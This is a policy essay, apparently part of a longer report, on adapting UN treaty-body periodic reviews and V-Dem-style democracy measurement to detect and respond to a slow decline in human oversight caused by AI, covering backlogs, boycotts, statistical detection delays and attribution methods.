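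A member of the Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination argued at the same meeting that the UN should scrap the simplified procedure. He said a committee's last concluding observations already set out what a state's next report should cover, and the committee needs to add only a short list of new themes if several years have passed. His committee now offers the procedure only to states whose reports are long overdue. Secretariat staff say this makes states that report on time feel penalized. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights was ready to offer the procedure but has stopped for lack of resources.

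An AI review that relied on advance questions could also miss problems that reviewers did not already suspect. Reviewers who asked a benefits agency about fraud decisions, for example, might not learn that its staff had lost the ability to decide disability claims. A fixed set of indicators in every report, supplemented by a few tailored questions, would reduce this risk.

### Follow-up and early warning between reviews

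Several committees ask the state for a written reply on a few urgent recommendations within a year or two, well before its next full report. The Human Rights Committee also grades these replies from A, for a largely satisfactory response, to E, for measures that go against the recommendation. This follow-up takes fewer resources than a full review, but it still requires staff time. The Committee on the Rights of the Child has given it up for lack of resources, according to Creamer and Simmons.

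Countries could do more of the follow-up themselves. More than fifty have created national bodies to prepare reports and track recommendations. Sarkin (2021), in *The Tensions that Exist in the Creation of National Mechanisms*, argues that if these bodies worked better, the review in Geneva could be shorter and cheaper. He also describes a conflict of interest, since such a body is usually part of the government, which wants to look transparent but also wants to control what the world hears about its record. This makes a national body a poor judge of whether ministries have kept their promises, though it can still remind them what they promised.

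The Committee on the Elimination of Racial Discrimination can also act without waiting for a state's next report. It set up an early-warning and urgent-action procedure in 1993. Its 2007 guidelines list signs that justify using the procedure, including new discriminatory laws, escalating racist violence or propaganda, large flows of refugees, and a persistent pattern of discrimination visible in social and economic indicators. The committee can't compel a government to do anything, but it can request information urgently, publish a decision with recommendations, offer to send some of its members to the country, or alert other parts of the UN.

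The indicator-based sign is a useful model for slow change because it allows a committee to act without a dramatic event. An AI review could set similar triggers in advance. For instance, if the share of planted errors that an agency's caseworkers caught fell below the minimum, the agency might have thirty days to explain itself in public, regardless of when its next review was due.

An early-warning procedure also needs a way to make decisions when the committee isn't meeting. In April 2026 the racial discrimination committee discussed handling urgent work between sessions through a "silent procedure", in which a text passes unless a member objects by a deadline. It had good reason to, since its August 2025 session was among those the UN cancelled.

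### Backlogs, cancellations and overdue reports

The UN has been short of cash since 2018, and the shortage became severe in 2024. According to ISHR's *UNGA81* (2026), the chairs of the ten treaty bodies told the General Assembly that they had lost about 40 percent of their scheduled 2026 meeting time to the shortage. The cancellations postponed 51 reviews of states and decisions on more than 100 individual complaints. The Human Rights Committee lost an entire session for the second year in a row. The Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights had one session cut from four weeks to two and a half.

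The chairs said that clearing the backlog of reports would take almost four years, up from two years in 2023. ISHR's *UN financial crisis* (2026) put the backlog at 332 reports in January 2026, and the secretariat expected the committees to complete about 86 reviews during the year. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take 3.9 years, even if no state submitted another report.

The chairs say the interval between two reviews of the same state could reach 14 years. In June the secretariat gave a higher estimate, an average of about 18 years. It divided the number of states that have ratified each treaty by the number of reviews that treaty's committee could hold with two sessions a year. Next year's budget could change both figures, so neither is a forecast. The interval may be longer than 18 years for some committees. The women's rights committee reviewed only eight states in 2026, and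 its treaty had 188 parties in 2016. At this pace, the committee would need more than 23 years to review each of them once.

These figures would be worse if states reported on time. At the end of 2023, by the UN's count, 143 states had a total of 483 reports overdue. If all of these had arrived by January 2026 on top of the existing backlog, the committees would have had 815 reports to review, or more than nine years of work. Late reporting predates the cash shortage. At the end of 2017, 25 of the 162 parties to the torture convention had never submitted their first report, which is due within a year of ratification, and Somalia's was 26 years late.

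The rules for allocating meeting time make recovery harder. A committee's time depends on how many reports it received in the previous four years. When states stop reporting, the committee gets fewer weeks, the remaining states wait longer, and they have even less reason to report on time. At the June meeting, one secretariat official asked why a state would hurry to write a report that nobody will read for four or five years. An AI review should get meeting time based on how many agencies and companies it has to cover, so that those that fail to report don't reduce the scrutiny of everyone.

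### The stalled eight-year calendar

As a remedy, the committee chairs have agreed on a fixed calendar, with a review of every state under each treaty every eight years. Governments and campaigners would know the dates well in advance, and a state could no longer delay its review by not writing a report.

The calendar depends on two things the committees lack, one of which is meeting time. The women's rights committee would have to review about 23 states a year, nearly three times as many as it managed in 2026. The secretariat simulated a calendar using the meeting time available in 2024, before the worst cuts, and got a 12-year cycle.

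Committees also need to be willing to review states that have not reported. They are allowed to do this using other sources, but all the committees together did so only once in 2024 and 2025. Governments know that a committee with hundreds of reports already waiting has little reason to spend scarce time on a state that has sent nothing.

Although states say they support reform, in November 2026 a General Assembly committee was about to adopt a resolution that, according to ISHR, repeated commitments from two years earlier and added no new measures. Leiden Law Blog concludes that the reforms are achievable but governments are unwilling to pay for them. Some of the committees' trouble comes from relying on a few large contributors. The expert who chaired the June meeting noted that two countries account for 42 percent of the UN's regular budget. An AI review that got most of its money from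 one or two of the governments it examined would be just as vulnerable, and should hold enough money for several cycles before the first begins.

### When a powerful state stays away

A powerful state can undermine a review by refusing to attend, as the United States did in November 2026 with the Universal Periodic Review. In this process, the UN Human Rights Council examines the record of all 193 UN members about every four to five years, whatever treaties they have ratified. It is run by states and is separate from the treaty bodies' reviews. Diplomats from other countries ask the questions and make the recommendations, while the treaty bodies use independent experts.

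The United States missed its UN human rights review in November 2025, and the council postponed the session by a year in the hope that the government would decide to attend. It did not attend on 10 November 2026 either, becoming the first country to boycott the process fully, and the council put the review off until January 2027 (Xinhua, *U.S. skips UN human rights review for second time*, 2026). The US government had left the council in 2025 and accused it of bias against the United States and Israel. A State Department spokesperson said that "we give no credibility to the agency" (Associated Press, carried by ABC News, 2026). The government argued that taking part would imply support for the council (CNA, *US skips UN human rights review, drawing criticism*, 2026).

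The boycott worked because the council's process produces no review or recommendations unless the country sends a delegation. Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) called on other states to impose consequences, and ISHR's *US skipping mandatory review requires immediate response from UN Human Rights Council* (2026) called for the council to respond at once. The American Civil Liberties Union and its allies asked the UN's human rights chief to present an update on rights in the United States early in 2027, which would partly substitute for the review because it wouldn't need the government's consent. Eric Tistounet, the council's first secretary, warned that the absence could damage the credibility of the whole process, and other critics feared that more governments would copy it.

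An AI review would be especially vulnerable to a boycott by the United States, which accounts for about three-quarters of the world's spending on AI infrastructure. A few companies, most of them American, also hold much of the evidence. To keep a boycott from stopping a review, the rules should let reviewers go ahead on the planned date without the absent party, using public records, shadow reports and information from its suppliers and customers. The resulting report would be less complete than a normal one, and reviewers should publish it with a list of unanswered questions.

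### Whether reviews reduce torture

Hardly anyone had tested whether reviews changed much, though most commentators had long assumed they did not. Creamer and Simmons tested this for the torture convention, using data on 154 states parties from 1988 to 2014. They measured results with a score by the political scientist Christopher Fariss, which covers torture, political killings, disappearances and arbitrary detention and corrects for changes over time in how strictly monitors judge abuses. Zero is the average for all countries and years, and one unit is a standard deviation.

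A simple comparison of reviewed and unreviewed states would be misleading because willing states report more. Creamer and Simmons dealt with this by weighting. In the invented example below, reviews have no effect, but willing governments both treat people better and are more likely to turn up for review.

| | Willing states | Reluctant states |
|---|---|---|
| Number of states | 100 | 100 |
| States reviewed this year | 80 | 20 |
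| Score, with or without a review | 1 | 0 |
| Weight of each reviewed state | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 |
| Weight of each unreviewed state | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 1 / 0.8 = 1.25 |

Before weighting, the reviewed states average 0.8 and the others 0.2, so reviews seem to raise the score by 0.6. Weighting makes each group count as 100 willing and 100 reluctant states. Both groups then average 0.5, which correctly shows no effect from the reviews.

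Creamer and Simmons estimated each state's chance of a review from factors including its wealth, population, democratic history, treaty ratifications, earlier scores and previous reviews. They then compared scores two years after a review. A single review had a small effect, 0.150 units, which they could barely distinguish from zero. The effect of accumulated reviews was clearer, with each additional review raising the score by about 0.235 units. By comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when a new president was purging authoritarian officers from the army and police.

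The weights can correct only for what the researchers measured. A government's sincerity may affect both its reporting and its treatment of prisoners, and no statistic captures it fully. Creamer and Simmons calculated that if reviewed states were better by 0.1 units for unmeasured reasons, that would be enough to make the effect no longer significant at the usual 5 percent level. That is less than half the size of the effect, so a moderate difference in sincerity could account for a good part of the finding. However, states that never reported started with better scores than those that did, and the reporting states later overtook them. This is hard to explain if only well-behaved governments take part.

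*The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights* (Creamer and Simmons, 2018) used a similar approach for the women's rights convention and also found that review had a significant positive effect, which accumulated over repeated reviews. The researchers read and scored all 621 reports that states submitted between 1982 and 2014. Countries were more likely to report if they were richer, larger or had ratified more human rights treaties, according to *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, a summary of the study from the University of Pennsylvania's law school.

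Both studies cover years in which a state that reported on time could expect a review about every four years, so three reviews took about eight years from first to last. At 14-year intervals they would take 28 years, and ministers, officials and campaigners would change several times in between. Nobody knows whether the effect would survive such long gaps.

### Four ways a review could change behaviour

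A committee in Geneva has no police and no budget to offer, so any effect must come through other people. In *The Proof Is in the Process*, Creamer and Simmons suggest four mechanisms:

- **Socialization of officials.** People who regularly explain their country's record to respected experts may come to share the experts' standards, or at least want their approval.
- **Learning and capacity building.** To write a report, civil servants have to collect figures and compare their laws with the treaty, and they may discover gaps that they had not noticed.
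- **Domestic mobilization.** Campaigners, journalists and legislators use the review to put pressure on the government.
- **Development of law.** Courts and regional human rights bodies draw on the committees' findings when they interpret rights.

They show that each mechanism is plausible but do not test which one causes the improvements. The evidence for socialization is that committee members had become less accusatory and more technical by the 2010s, which psychologists would expect to make them more persuasive, and that states' reports improved. However, officials may only have learned what the committee likes to read.

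The evidence is most direct for domestic mobilization. Creamer and Simmons searched leading newspapers in fifteen Latin American countries and found that coverage of the torture convention jumped in the year of a review and stayed higher the year after. In Venezuela, which had reported irregularly, the press hardly mentioned the convention's committee until a review in 2014 led to 25 articles. The women's rights study counted 1,026 shadow reports for the 182 state reports submitted between 2007 and 2014. About a third of the shadow reports came from groups within the country under review.

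Legislators used the findings too, though slowly. In May 2009 the torture committee told Chile to bring its definition of torture into line with the treaty. By September the president had proposed a law that cited the recommendation, but the lower house never passed it. Ten deputies tried again in 2014, and a law passed in November 2016, seven and a half years after the review. Legislators had dropped an article from it that would have ruled out amnesties and statutes of limitations for torturers. Argentina took eight years to create the national body for preventing torture that the committee had asked for in 2004, and acted only after UN inspectors visited in 2012. Several senators referred to the committee in the debate.

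In both countries, the recommendation gave politicians who already wanted the reform another argument for it. That is useful, but a delay of seven or eight years would be far too long for AI if Benjamin Todd is right that gradual disempowerment might take only five to ten years.

### The sceptical studies

Two well-known studies reached gloomier conclusions. Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) compared 166 countries over nearly forty years. Hathaway, a lawyer, found that countries that had ratified a treaty often had worse records than she would otherwise have expected. *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005), by Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui, examined government repression from 1976 to 1999. They argued that many governments ratify treaties for show and sometimes behave worse afterwards, because they get credit for ratifying without having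 to give anything up. They also found that countries with closer links to international civil society treated people better.

These results concern ratification, and a state can ratify a treaty and then never report, so they do not directly contradict those of Creamer and Simmons. Both ratification studies relied on scores with the kind of bias that Clark and Sikkink described. When Fariss adjusted for this bias, the relationship between ratification and good practice became positive. The sceptics' warning about window dressing still matters for AI. A government or company could gain a good reputation by joining a review and then do nothing, so reviewers should publish who attended and whose reports are overdue as prominently as their findings.

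Case studies are a better challenge to the claim that reviews work, because they follow particular recommendations. In a 2014 book subtitled *Paper-pushing or policy prompting?*, Jasper Krommendijk traced what happened to recommendations in the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland, rich democracies with capable civil services where one might expect the committees to do well. He found that most recommendations had little effect, and that the exceptions usually depended on campaigners, members of parliament or others in the country who took them up. C.H. Heyns and Frans Viljoen studied a wider range of countries and found that governments had flagrantly ignored some recommendations but followed others. For example, Egypt released prisoners and Colombia disbanded armed civilian groups.

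The two kinds of evidence are compatible. If one recommendation in ten leads to a reform, a case study will record nine failures, while a statistical study of many countries over 25 years may still detect a small average improvement. Both also suggest that the improvement depends largely on domestic groups, although their attention does not guarantee it. Mexico's legislators cited the women's rights convention more often than others in the region, yet discrimination and violence against women persisted.

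### Relying on groups that AI might weaken

A review that works through domestic groups is least effective where those groups are weak. Creamer and Simmons chose Latin America for their closer study partly because it has relatively democratic institutions, active civil society and a fairly free press. They do not expect mobilization to work well in stable autocracies, where the risk of repression is too great. Local groups also submit more shadow reports as torture becomes more common, but are reluctant to submit them where a government tortures systematically.

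If Kulveit and colleagues are right, the spread of AI could weaken the same groups in today's democracies. A union has less influence over an agency that no longer needs its members. Newspapers may have fewer readers when most people get their news from a few AI assistants, whose owners might prefer not to draw attention to a critical review. Legislators who rely on AI systems for advice might not see the findings unless those systems mention them. The decline that the review is meant to detect would then also make it less likely that anyone acts on its findings.

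AI could also help these groups. A small claimants' charity that can't afford a statistician can now use AI to analyse thousands of refusals and draft a shadow report in a day. But agencies and companies can do the same, and a committee that already lacks time could receive hundreds of polished submissions with no easy way to tell which come from real claimants. Reviewers might have to give more weight to groups that can show who their members are and let someone check their cases.

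A designer can prepare for weaker domestic groups by having reviewers track their activity as an indicator. Reviewers can count how many independent local groups submit shadow reports, how many newspapers cover the review, and how often legislators refer to it. If twelve groups took part in the first review and four in the third, the committee should find out why, even if every other figure has improved.

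The rules can also make some consequences of a finding automatic, so that they don't depend on a campaign. A law could require the legislature to debate each report within six months, and the minister to accept or reject every recommendation in writing. It could bar an agency from extending its AI system to new kinds of claims until the agency passed a repeat test. Some of the review's budget could pay for shadow reports by groups with no money from the agency or its suppliers. A government could repeal such a law, but it would have to do so openly.

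## Telling a slow decline from noise, and tracing it to AI

If a law requires an agency to respond whenever a result falls, reviewers must be able to tell a real fall from a chance one. They also need some idea of the cause. If an agency's staff start making more mistakes, the agency may have bought an AI system, cut its training budget or received harder cases.

### How long a slow decline stays hidden

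Suppose that caseworkers who check AI decisions in a benefits office catch 80 percent of planted errors, and that this share falls by two percentage points a year, so that the true share is 72 percent after four years. Suppose also that each round of testing uses 400 files that contain a planted error.

By chance, any round of 400 files will give a result somewhat above or below the true share. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For the difference between two rounds of *n* files, with true shares *p*₁ and *p*₂, it is:

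standard error = √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

The standard error of the difference here is 3 percentage points, so a fall of eight points is about 2.7 standard errors. In a conventional 5 percent test, a measured difference counts as a change only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, or about 5.9 points. When nothing has changed, the test still gives a false alarm one time in twenty. When the true fall is eight points, the measured fall might be five or eleven, and the test detects it about three times in four.

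This assumes that the two rounds differ only by chance. But new testers may write slightly harder files, or the office may change its software between rounds. If such changes in method add a random error of four points to each round, the standard error for a fall of 18 points is √(4² + 4² + 3.1²), or about 6.5 points. To have an 80 percent chance of finding a fall, reviewers need it to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 18 points, which takes nine years at two points a year.

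| Years since the decline began | True share caught | Chance of finding the fall, same method | Chance with changes in method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 11% | 6% |
| 2 | 76% | 28% | 10% |
| 4 | 72% | 76% | 24% |
| 5 | 70% | 91% | 34% |
| 9 | 62% | over 99% | 79% |
| 14 | 52% | over 99% | 99% |

Testing more files would barely help. Even with an unlimited number, changes in method would leave reviewers with less than that 80 percent chance of detecting a fall smaller than about 16 points. A designer with extra money should therefore spend it on keeping the files and scoring rules constant.

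Testing more often helps somewhat. If reviewers test every year and fit a line through all the results, they need about seven years instead of nine to detect a slow decline. But each extra comparison adds a chance of a false alarm. Reviewers who compared each of ten annual results with the first would have a nearly 30% chance of at least one false alarm, even if nothing had changed. They could set a stricter threshold, but they would then detect real declines later.

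### Adding the wait for the review

Detection delay also includes the wait for the next test and the time it takes to publish the findings. The table below assumes that the decline starts just after a test and that findings are published a year after each test. It shows the first test with roughly an 80 percent chance or better of detecting the decline.

| Interval between tests | Changes in method | Year of that test | True share caught then | True share when findings appear |
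|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | No | 5 | 70% | 68% |
| 5 years | No | 5 | 70% | 68% |
| 1 year | Yes | 9 | 62% | 60% |
| 5 years | Yes | 10 | 60% | 58% |
| 14 years | Yes or no | 14 | 52% | 50% |

Five-yearly tests do as well as annual ones here only because the decline starts at a convenient time. If it began a year after a test, the next test would come four years into the decline, when the chance of finding it is three in four. Reviewers who missed it would have to wait until the ninth year of the decline to test again.

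If the tests were 14 years apart, the interval UN treaty bodies now face, the second would leave almost no doubt about the decline, but by then caseworkers would be missing nearly half the errors. A backlog would add to the delay. If the agency's report waited four years for review, the committee would be discussing a figure eight points higher than the current one.

### How V-Dem turns expert ratings into scores

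Tracking democratic decline is the closest real test of such a system, because the decline is often slow and cannot be measured directly. The largest project in the field is Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), based at the University of Gothenburg. According to *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), more than 4,200 scholars and other experts contribute to V-Dem, and its data cover 202 countries and territories from 1789 to 2025.

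Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues explain in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* that experts answer narrow questions, such as how much violence accompanied an election, rather than rating "democracy" as a whole. The experts choose each answer from a short scale with a written definition for each level. A statistical model then combines the answers, adjusting for some experts being stricter than others and giving less weight to those whose ratings move in the opposite direction to their colleagues'. Where experts disagree, the model's estimates have a wider range of uncertainty.

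V-Dem combines these results into indices that run from 0 to 1. Its Electoral Democracy Index has five parts. Two of them, the share of adults who may vote and whether voters choose their officials, are largely factual. The others cover freedom of association, freedom of expression and clean elections, and each draws on six to nine expert ratings. The Liberal Democracy Index adds checks on the executive, civil liberties and the rule of law.

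V-Dem's model can correct for one strict expert, but not for all of them becoming stricter together. Suppose Anna usually rates a country's press freedom at 3 and Ben rates it at 2. The model can use their other ratings to estimate how much harsher Ben is. But if both lower their ratings by one point in the same year because the news has made them gloomier, the result looks the same as a real decline. Knutsen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Since 2020, V-Dem has asked new experts to also rate selected dates back to 1900, so that they judge recent years against a longer history.

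### How late V-Dem finds a decline

V-Dem's world average for liberal democracy peaked at 0.41 in 2012 and has since fallen by 10 percent. The fall has been statistically significant only since 2020, eight years after the peak. Weighting countries by population puts the peak in 2003 and the fall at 30 percent.

V-Dem has a rule to avoid mistaking noise for decline in individual countries. An episode of "autocratization", or movement away from democracy, begins when a country's score on the Electoral Democracy Index falls by more than 0.01 in a year. V-Dem counts the episode only if the total fall exceeds 0.1 within several years, and then dates it from the start of the decline. A country that loses slightly more than 0.01 a year therefore takes almost a decade to qualify, and one that loses 0.009 a year may never qualify.

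Nord and colleagues list ten countries that met the rule for the first time with the 2025 data. They also give a start date for each episode, so actual detection delays can be calculated.

| Country | Last year before the decline | Years to the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Croatia | 2012 | 13 |
| Cambodia | 2015 | 10 |
| Togo | 2016 | 9 |
| United Kingdom | 2020 | 5 |
| Italy | 2021 | 4 |
| Madagascar, Slovakia, Slovenia | 2022 | 3 |
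| Kuwait, United States | 2023 | 2 |

The median delay is three and a half years, even with new data every year. This probably understates the problem, because the list omits declines that V-Dem has not yet found. But V-Dem recalculates the scores for all past years annually, so revisions may explain part of a long delay. The previous report listed six of the ten countries as close to the threshold, which suggests that an AI review should also publish a list of cases close to its threshold.

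The rule can also miss a situation that is bad but no longer getting worse. Russia and Türkiye are no longer on the list of declining countries because they have become stable autocracies. Similarly, an office whose caseworkers had stopped catching any errors would show no further decline, so reviewers need to report the level as well as the trend.

### The dispute over global backsliding

The main challenge to expert-based measures of democracy comes from the political scientists Little and Meng, who prefer indicators that need less judgement, such as whether governing parties lose elections. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding*, they report that these measures of electoral competition, and many others, did not decline over the decade they studied. They accept that democracy has eroded in some countries, but think the apparent global decline could partly reflect experts'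 exposure to alarming news. They also reasonably ask why, if leaders have weakened people's rights, those leaders are not staying in power longer.

Knutsen and colleagues, who work on V-Dem, looked for signs that its experts had become more pessimistic in general. General pessimism should have lowered scores almost everywhere, but from 2012 to 2022 only 32 countries declined significantly, 11 improved, and more than 100 showed no significant change. Ratings of free expression fell much more often than ratings of vote buying. Experts can also revise their old ratings, and those who had become more pessimistic might be expected to do so. Fewer than 1.4 percent changed a rating for any of the variables tested, and those who did were not consistently more pessimistic.

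Knutsen and colleagues also criticize the alternative, factual indicators, because coding them takes judgement too. In one well-known election dataset, two coders agreed in 83 percent of cases on average. Little and Meng's index also has gaps, with at least a quarter of the indicators missing for 43 percent of country-years. Little and Meng reply that they never meant the index to score individual countries, and that none of the tests for bias directly checks for a shift that all experts share.

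*Global Trends and Expert Perceptions* (Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that came closer to testing this. It involved 334 V-Dem experts, 88 percent of whom thought global democracy had declined over the past decade. Half of the experts answered a question about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country, and half answered it after. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rating for their own country was 0.31 when the global question came first and 0.35 when it came later, a difference that could be due to chance. Oddly, answering the global question first did make experts significantly more pessimistic about restaurants in their country.

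This is reassuring, but the experiment can't rule out a modest bias. The range of uncertainty includes an effect as large as 0.11, and one survey question is a weak substitute for years of bad news. Marquardt and colleagues also compared experts' views with their actual ratings and found only a small association between pessimism about the world and those ratings. But the average change in the liberal democracy ratings from 2012 to 2023 was also small, at 3 percent of the scale, so a bias too small to matter for Hungary could still matter for a world average.

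The sides are closer than their titles suggest. *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, by Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues, used observable facts to predict experts' scores and concluded that democracy had declined. Little and Meng point out that this trend is almost identical to their own and well within the margin of error. Their index ended in 2020, the year in which V-Dem's global decline became statistically significant. *Assaults on Judicial Independence under the Pretense of Modernization* (2025), a study of Venezuela's courts, still describes scholars as divided over V-Dem's concepts and possible biases.

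An AI review should collect both kinds of evidence and investigate when they disagree. *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (Democratic Erosion, 2025) also recommends considering records of particular events, which show how a decline unfolds but are hard to add up across countries. If an expert panel reported weaker oversight while caseworkers caught as many planted errors as before, reviewers should ask the panel which events changed its mind.

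### Lawful changes that a checklist misses

Knutsen and colleagues offer one reason factual measures might miss a real decline. In many recent cases, elected leaders gradually concentrated power without stuffing ballot boxes or banning the opposition. Hungary's government, for example, removed checks on its power step by step after 2010, and V-Dem has classed the country as an electoral autocracy since 2018.

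Reviewers using a checklist judge each rule by itself, but a rule's effect depends on the other rules. Ecuador abolished term limits under Rafael Correa so that he could seek a third term. Turkey adopted them under Recep Tayyip Erdoğan as part of changes that centralized authority. A checklist item for term limits would have lowered Ecuador's score and raised Turkey's. Many respected parliamentary democracies have no term limits.

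Checklists also tend to be easy to pass. One index of legislative competition that Little and Meng use has seven levels, and the lowest five all describe parliaments in which opposition parties won no seats. A country can lose a lot of press freedom and judicial independence without leaving the top level. The question "Does a person approve each decision?" is a similarly easy test for AI.

Suppose a benefits agency moves appeals online, then lets its AI system draft the replies, and later requires a manager's consent to overturn a draft. Each change is lawful and has a respectable purpose, but together they may leave a claimant with nobody who can easily correct a mistake. Reviewers could notice this by following a sample of wrongful refusals through the whole process every few years.

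### When monitors become stricter

Human rights researchers have argued about a similar problem for longer. Scores of how governments treat people, based on reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, have not improved in decades. Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that treatment did improve, but the scores hid this because monitors came to look harder and in more places, and to count more acts as abuse. Moore's summary, in *The Trajectory of Public Opinion about Torture*, is that governments limited the worst abuses under pressure, and monitors moved on to criticizing lesser ones that were still illegal.

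Fariss's statistical model lets the standard behind the reports change from year to year. It separates that change from a change in behaviour by comparing the reports with steadier evidence, such as records of mass killings and similar events. If a country gets the same score in 1980 and 2010 but mass killings have become much rarer, the model treats the later score as reflecting a stricter standard.

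David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov question whether the standard is really changing, and whether mass killings belong to the same process as other abuses. The second objection is more serious, because a government might stop massacres but torture prisoners as much as before, and the model could then score its unchanged record on torture as an improvement. Fariss (2019) defends his result in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, and says in an appendix that the critics provide little evidence for their view. Creamer and Simmons used Fariss's scores to estimate that periodic reviews reduce abuse, so anyone who rejects his correction should have less confidence in their estimate.

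Publicity about AI failures might make experts judge more strictly, so that their ratings fall without a real decline. People might also get used to less oversight and overlook a real decline. Asking people to compare the present with their memory of the past does not settle whether conditions or standards have changed. Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that in July 2026, Democrats in the United States rated the country's democracy in 2024 at 52 out of 100, though they had rated it 62 at the time. Comparing their current rating with the remembered one would miss almost all of the large fall that their original ratings show.

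Reviewers can measure a change in rating standards by having a new panel rate old evidence. Suppose a panel rates an agency's oversight at 70 in 2027. In 2032, a new panel rates the 2027 file at 64 and the current file at 60, with the dates removed from both. The published score has fallen by ten points, but six of those come from the new panel's stricter standards and four from a decline in the agency's oversight.

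An AI model might rate indicators more consistently over time than human experts do, but replacing the model between reviews could create a false trend. In *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025), two models rated V-Dem's indicators and mostly agreed with the human experts. When they differed from the experts, one model was consistently too pessimistic and the other too generous. To avoid a false trend, a review would have to keep the old model or have both the old and new models rate the same files.

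### Tracing a decline to AI

Once reviewers know that a decline is real, they can ask whether AI caused it. The simplest approach is to compare an agency before and after it adopts AI, but the result also includes the effects of everything else that happened in those years. It is better to compare offices that have adopted AI with offices that have not, which is often possible because governments introduce a system in some offices before others.

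In the invented example below, each group of offices is tested every three years by deciding a sample of closed claims without AI. The table gives the share each group decides correctly.

| Offices | 2027 | 2030 | 2033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt AI just after the 2027 test | 90% | 80% | 74% |
| Adopt AI just after the 2030 test | 88% | 84% | 74% |
| Have not adopted AI by 2033 | 89% | 85% | 81% |

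Between 2027 and 2030, accuracy fell by ten points in the first group. It also fell by four points in the offices without AI, perhaps because experienced staff retired. The estimated effect of AI is the difference, a drop of six points. When the second group adopted AI, its accuracy fell by ten points while the remaining offices again lost four, which gives the same estimate. Another cause could explain these extra drops only if it affected each group just after that group adopted AI, which is possible but less likely.

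Reviewers would do better to compare the second group with offices that have not yet adopted AI than with the first group. If they compared it with the first group after 2030, they would find an effect of only four points, because AI was still reducing accuracy in the first group.

The method works only if accuracy would have changed by the same amount in every group without AI. This may not be true if agencies buy AI for offices that are already struggling. Reviewers can check whether accuracy was changing at the same rate in each group before adoption, and look for budget cuts, new laws or changes in the kind of claims that affected one group more than another. Staff in the comparison offices may also be using AI on their own phones, which would make its effect look smaller than it is. The best protection is to have the government choose at random which offices receive the system first.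 This costs little, but reviewers have to ask for it before the system arrives.

Few agencies will have enough data for anything more elaborate. *Trajectory-Aware Reliability Modeling of Democratic Systems* (2026) uses V-Dem indicators for 139 countries over about 35 years, yet warns that series this short limit which models researchers can estimate. An agency tested every five years would have three results after a decade.

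The largest changes are the hardest to trace to AI. If a few AI assistants reach nearly everyone in the same year, no country remains as a comparison group. Reviewers could compare industries or regions that use AI more with those that use it less, but this may miss effects that spread everywhere. For example, if AI companies became powerful enough to shape national tax law, every region would be affected. Reviewers would then have to use documents and interviews to trace particular decisions to the people and systems that influenced them. This can establish what happened in one case, but not how much of a national trend AI caused.

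### Acting before the cause is certain

Reviewers should be able to act before they have established the cause of a decline, provided the response takes little effort and can be reversed. The duty to justify a decline already works this way, since the agency must explain it and reviewers don't have to prove its cause. Waiting also carries risks. Carolina Plescia, quoted in Rudolphina's *Democracy Report 2026*, stresses early action against democratic decline because damaged institutions are much harder to repair.

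As a rough guide, a response is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the probability that AI is causing the decline, *L* is the loss the response would prevent if it is, and *C* is the cost of the response. Suppose that pausing the spread of an AI system for six months costs $1 million and would prevent a loss of skills that would cost $10 million in retraining. The pause is worthwhile if the probability is above 10 percent. Scrapping the system at a cost of $8 million to prevent the same loss would require a probability above 80 percent.

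A wrong diagnosis can make things worse. If accuracy fell because the agency had lost its experienced caseworkers, removing the AI would give the remaining staff more work without making them more skilled. Repeated false alarms would also give agencies a reason to ignore the review. Reviewers should therefore begin with steps that help whatever the cause, such as another test, more time for each case or a pause in further automation. They should compare offices before taking steps that make sense only if AI caused the decline.

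### When AI moves faster than the review

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI systems that do most AI research could compress years of progress into months. If AI research were fully automated and nothing else slowed it, the pace of progress could increase tenfold within about a year and a half. The paper also reports that AI completed 1 percent of research and development work at Anthropic with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent in August. An annual review held each March would not have detected this rise until 2027.

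A faster decline is easier to measure but leaves less time to respond. If the caseworkers in the first example lost ten points a year instead of two, an annual test with an unchanged method would have a 91 percent chance of finding the decline after one year. With changes in method, the chance would be 87 percent after two years. A review every five years would also find the decline, but by then caseworkers would be catching only 30 percent of errors. The objection is therefore a strong argument against holding reviews years apart, but a much weaker one against measuring at all.

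Political change can be measured frequently. Bright Line Watch regularly asks political scientists to rate American democracy from 0 to 100. Their average rating fell from 67 in November 2024 to 55 in February 2025, then partly recovered to 60 by July 2026. A survey every four years could have missed both the fall and the recovery. Frequent surveys can still be biased, and Bright Line Watch adjusts some of its experts' forecasts because past ones were too pessimistic. Some indicators also can't be updated until certain events happen. According to V-Dem, its liberal democracy score for the United States fell by 24 percent in one year, but its election indicators could not change because 2025 had no national election.

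Institutions may also change more slowly than AI models. Chan and colleagues note that experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow AI's effects. An agency, for example, has to buy a system, connect it to its records and decide which staff to keep. Competition could shorten these steps, but nobody knows by how much. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* estimates that without safeguards, humans would lose the ability to recover control in 15 to 20 years, but this estimate comes from a simulation rather than data. Todd's estimate of five to ten years for gradual disempowerment would leave much less time to correct mistakes.

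A monitoring program could measure more often when change speeds up. Companies and agencies would report a few figures every quarter, such as the share of work that AI does without close supervision. If that share rose by more than ten percentage points in a quarter, tests of human oversight would move from once a year to once a quarter. Full reviews could remain several years apart, since their main purpose is to interpret the trends and check the method.

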